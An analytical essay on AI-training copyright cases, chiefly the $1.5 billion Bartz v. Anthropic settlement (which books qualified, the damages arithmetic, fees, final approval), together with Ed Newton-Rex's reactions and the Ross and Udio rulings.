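According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the first appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled on 29 September 2026, in a case about a different sort of competition. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law in court opinions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, upheld the Delaware judgment against Ross, reasoning that it had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. Newton-Rex had hailed the original judgment in February 2025 as the first major win for rights-holders in an AI copyright suit.

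The Ross appeal ruling supports his general claim that competition matters, including when a company copies only to train. But the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026), whereas both California judges found training a language model highly transformative. A court can also find harm from a direct rival without deciding whether a flood of dissimilar works would count as harm. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which had filed a brief against Meta. However, the appeal judges made a point of saying that Ross was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported, and their decision does not bind courts in California or New York.

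The OpenAI litigation is a closer test of the dilution argument. In September 2026, Microsoft asked the Manhattan court to rule that training on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. Bledsoe (2026) noted in *WTF now?! #59* that outsiders had filed more than 50 briefs by 4 November, including one from Sag. The plaintiffs include news publishers, who are better placed to argue dilution than the novelists who sued Meta, because Chhabria thought readers care less about who or what wrote a news article.

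## The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement and what he made of it

Alsup's ruling that fair use did not cover Anthropic's pirated library left the company facing a trial over damages, which he scheduled for 1 December 2025. At first only three writers could have received damages, but on 17 July Alsup certified a class action that included other authors and publishers, according to the International Publishers Association's *Judge approves $1.5bn AI copyright settlement*. The Decoder's *Anthropic settles with authors who sued* (2025) reported that Anthropic then said it was under existential pressure, citing potential damages in the billions.

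The two sides reached a deal within six weeks. A filing in a federal appeals court disclosed it on 26 August, according to Associated Press' *Book authors hail ‘historic settlement’ as Anthropic dodges trial* (2025). The authors' lawyers announced the terms on 5 September, and Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September.

### Which books counted

The class covers anyone who owns the right to reproduce a book on an agreed list of works. To be on the list, a book had to be in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) also requires an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers that publishers and Amazon give to books. Finally, as Despoina Farmaki explained on a City University blog, the owner must have registered the book with the US Copyright Office within three months of publication, or within five years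 of publication and before 10 August 2022.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, but only 482,460 works made the list. Foreign authors were less likely to qualify. Wolters Kluwer's post *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out that they often don't register their books in the United States, because basic copyright protection doesn't depend on registration. Many of the British writers Newton-Rex campaigns for may therefore have had books in LibGen but no claim on the fund.

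### What each side gave up

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest. It would have owed another $3,000 for every work beyond 500,000, but the final list was shorter than that. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It did not have to withdraw or retrain Claude.

In return, the class gave up its claims over how Anthropic acquired, kept and used the listed books before 25 August 2025. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement by one of the two law firms leading the case for the authors, class members can still sue over anything Claude writes, whether before or after that date, over Anthropic's later conduct, and over any book not on the list.

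The agreement does not include a training licence. The authors' lawyers presented this as a protection, and it is one if a higher court decides that training requires permission. But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic needs no licence to train on books it has bought, so for now the authors cannot prevent that training by withholding one. The settlement also ended the case in which they might have appealed against that part of his decision.

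### Why both sides settled

Statutory damages let a copyright owner collect without proving a loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 listed works, the total award could therefore be anywhere from about $362 million to $72.4 billion.

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
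| Settlement, before fees | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Top of the ordinary range | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum it could have owed if it had lost, and about 2% of the maximum. It had reason to fear the larger awards in the table, since a jury would have heard that Amodei chose piracy to avoid a "slog". Wolters Kluwer attributes the settlement to the risk that a defeat could have cost the company more than it was worth. That was true at its March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, but no longer true by early September, when investors valued it at $183 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5bn to settle lawsuit over using pirated books*. Even so, an award of $30,000 per book would have used up all of the $13 billion the company had just raised.

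The authors' decision to settle is harder to explain from the table alone. If a jury had awarded $30,000 a book, they would have done better at trial as long as they had more than about a one in ten chance of keeping and collecting the money. But they could not count on an award near $30,000, and any award had to survive an appeal. Their lawyers warned in court papers, quoted in the forum post *Huge win for Anthropic*, of reversal "particularly where a fair use defense is in play". Anthropic had already argued that Chhabria's Meta ruling treated mass downloading from LibGen as fair use. If the Ninth Circuit had agreed with Chhabria, the authors could have ended up with nothing. Anthropic might also have been unable to pay a huge verdict in full.

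### Final approval

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case after Alsup retired, and she approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Some authors had objected that it was too small, paid the lawyers too much or wrongly excluded some copyright owners. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that she overruled the objections, writing that complaints about the size did not reflect "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial".

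The objectors did better on fees, at least in effect. Wolters Kluwer had expected the lawyers to seek up to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million, and the judge allowed roughly $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

By the end of October 2025, rights-holders had claimed only 12% of the listed works. The Associated Press reported in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) that they had claimed about 91% by the time of approval. The fund goes only to those who claim, so unclaimed books raise everyone else's share. After lawyers' fees but before administrative costs, each claimed work should bring in nearly $3,200. By default, half of that goes to the publisher, so an author with one book on the list might receive around $1,600.

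Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said at the time that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". It is only a trial judge's decision, and the settlement means no appeal court will review it in this case.

### Newton-Rex's reaction

LunarCrush's selection of Newton-Rex's posts from August and September 2025 includes none about the settlement. On 26 August, the day the settlement was disclosed, he told Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that paying for training data "levels the playing field". That is his general position on licensing, and he did not mention Anthropic. The day after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, Newton-Rex criticised Adobe for adding other companies' image models to Photoshop.

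His first comments on the deal in that selection came about two months after the disclosure. On 30 October, he described Universal Music's agreement with the AI music company Udio as the second major copyright settlement in generative AI, after *Bartz*. Three days later he listed the Anthropic settlement among recent gains for creatives, writing that it "gets $1.5B to rights holders" and that people expected other settlements to follow. His approval was brief and based on the money. He did not mention that Anthropic had received no licence, or that Alsup's training ruling would now go unappealed.

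The LunarCrush selection ends in mid-February 2026, five months before the judge gave the settlement final approval, so it cannot show whether he changed his mind then.

### What the Udio deal had that Anthropic's lacked

Newton-Rex was much more positive about Udio's settlement with Universal, which had sued Udio over its use of recordings. He called the deal a big win for creatives, wrote an article about it for Music Business Worldwide, and said of the day's news that "there are good days and bad days. Today is a good day." As part of the settlement, Udio immediately stopped users from downloading songs. It planned to become a closed service where people could remix artists' music with the artists' permission and share the results only within the service. Newton-Rex cited a report in *Billboard* that musicians who opted in would be paid for both training and outputs.

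These terms address nearly every objection he raised in 2023. Artists would choose whether to take part, and they would earn something each time the company used their work. Keeping the songs inside Udio would also limit how much a model trained on those artists could compete with them, which he singled out as an advantage. Anthropic's settlement, by contrast, pays authors once for copies Anthropic took years earlier. Their consent doesn't affect what Anthropic trains on next, and Claude can still write thrillers and history books for anyone who wants them.

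The comparison is a little unfair to the authors' lawyers. Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, so Anthropic had no legal need to buy permission and little reason to let authors restrict its product. The public also knows far more about the authors' deal, because a court had to examine it and hear objections. Newton-Rex acknowledged that he was judging the Udio agreement from "the little that is known". A record company's settlement also does not guarantee that its musicians will be well paid.

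### Hoping that someone refuses to settle

On 21 January 2026, Newton-Rex discussed an amended lawsuit accusing the chipmaker Nvidia of training on millions of books from Anna's Archive. By his summary, the complaint alleges that Anna's Archive told Nvidia the books were illegally acquired, and that Nvidia approved the transfer anyway. He thought the case was heading for another billion-dollar settlement, but hoped that the plaintiffs in one of these cases would refuse to settle and "push it all the way".

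He gave no reason, but the terms of the Anthropic deal suggest one. According to Wolters Kluwer, plaintiffs' lawyers now try to avoid arguing over whether training is fair use and sue over the downloading instead. The law professor Ed Lee calls this "the shadow library strategy". It can produce very large settlements while leaving companies free to train on books they buy. Only an appeal court could rule that training itself needs permission and bind all the trial courts below it.

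Such a court could also set the opposite precedent. Chhabria excused Meta's downloads from Anna's Archive, the library also cited in the Nvidia complaint, because Meta wanted the books for training. An author who turned down $3,000 to test the question in court might lose the argument for every other author too, and lawyers for a class have to put its members' interests ahead of a wider campaign. Newton-Rex's hope is reasonable for a campaigner, who would gain a great deal from a favourable precedent without giving up any money, but it is a lot to ask of a novelist.

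Some rights-holders have taken that risk. Reuters reported in July 2026 that authors and publishers who opted out of the Anthropic settlement were suing the company separately. Music publishers have sued it too. Lawyers in an earlier music case learned from *Bartz* that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to download LibGen, which contained well over a thousand illegal copies of songbooks, sheet music and similar works. When publishers filed a new suit in January 2026, Newton-Rex said it could be the biggest AI copyright case so far and quoted their estimate of more than $3 billion in potential statutory damages. At the maximum rate, that would cover about 20,000 songs, with damages per song nearly fifty times the settlement's payment per book.

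### The unsealed papers

Evidence from the *Bartz* case continued to emerge after the parties settled. On 9 February 2026, Newton-Rex wrote about testimony by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. He said Mann had downloaded Books3 in the month Anthropic was founded and LibGen within a few months of the founding. Alsup's findings confirm that Mann downloaded both libraries in the first half of 2021.

Newton-Rex added that Mann admitted to having downloaded LibGen earlier, while working at OpenAI. Alsup's findings concern Anthropic and cannot confirm that. Newton-Rex also cited a November 2025 opinion by Judge Ona Wang in the authors' case against OpenAI. By his account, she recorded a lawyer's admission that OpenAI had made a dataset from LibGen and used it to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He called piracy "critical" to the early days of both companies. His evidence shows that they used pirated books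 but not that they needed them, and Anthropic could have bought its books instead.

The document in which Dario Amodei argued for sharing profits with creators is more surprising. In a post collected by LunarCrush, Newton-Rex wrote that Amodei also worried about large companies using books "to extract concentrated profits". The next day, Newton-Rex posted a link to the full court filing so that his followers could check the summary. How far the document reflects Anthropic's views depends on when Amodei wrote it and for whom, because a private essay on economics is not company policy.

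The idea of sharing profits fits poorly with Alsup's account of a chief executive who found lawful buying too much trouble, though a person can believe in it and still take a shortcut. The settlement did not put the idea into practice. It pays authors a fixed sum because Anthropic pirated their books, whereas a share of profits would grow with Claude's earnings. Writers whose books the company bought second-hand and scanned get nothing from the fund for that use.

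### Did Anthropic train Claude on pirated books?

Newton-Rex's list of models trained on pirated books, posted on 14 February 2026, includes two versions of Claude. This may appear to contradict the settlement, in which Anthropic certified that it had not used material from LibGen or PiLiMi in any commercial model.

The difference is explained by Books3, the pirate library that Newton-Rex, in his post of 9 February, said was used to train the two Claude models. The certification does not mention Books3, and the class that Alsup certified covers only LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic could therefore have trained Claude on Books3 and still have signed a truthful statement about the other two libraries. The word "commercial" also leaves open the possibility of experiments with models that the company never sold. Alsup's order confirms that Anthropic had Books3, but the claim that it was used to train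 those two models rests on the testimony as Newton-Rex reports it.

He was more careful on this point than some of the coverage. The Associated Press wrote that Anthropic would pay authors after using pirated copies of their works to train Claude, but the company denied using copies from the two libraries in the settlement for that purpose. An author whose book was in Books3 but not on the list receives no money, even if that copy did help to train Claude, but has not given up the right to sue over it.

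### The Authors Guild and the plaintiffs

When the lawyers announced the settlement, Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, called it "an excellent result for authors, publishers, and rightsholders generally" and stressed its deterrent effect on other companies that might pirate books. But the Guild shares Newton-Rex's larger aim. Its policy director, Umair Kazi, told NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that licences would make training legal and could restrict what a chatbot does with a book, such as by barring it from writing sequels. He said such deals were still rare because the big AI companies were all in litigation over training.

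Charles Graeber, one of the three writers who brought the case, was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had held together against Anthropic and won a meaningful sum, but he hesitated to call it an outright victory. He expected about $3,100 for each of his two books, and had spent more than two years travelling, discussing strategy and turning down work. "I'm much poorer for this settlement, ironically," he said. The agreement also provided $50,000 for each named plaintiff, subject to the court's approval, but few authors could afford to take on such a case for the money.

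Andrea Bartz, the first named plaintiff, made the argument closest to Newton-Rex's. She told NPR that fair use made little sense when companies were using the technology "to essentially try to put us out of a job". Because she settled, other authors would have to take that complaint to court.
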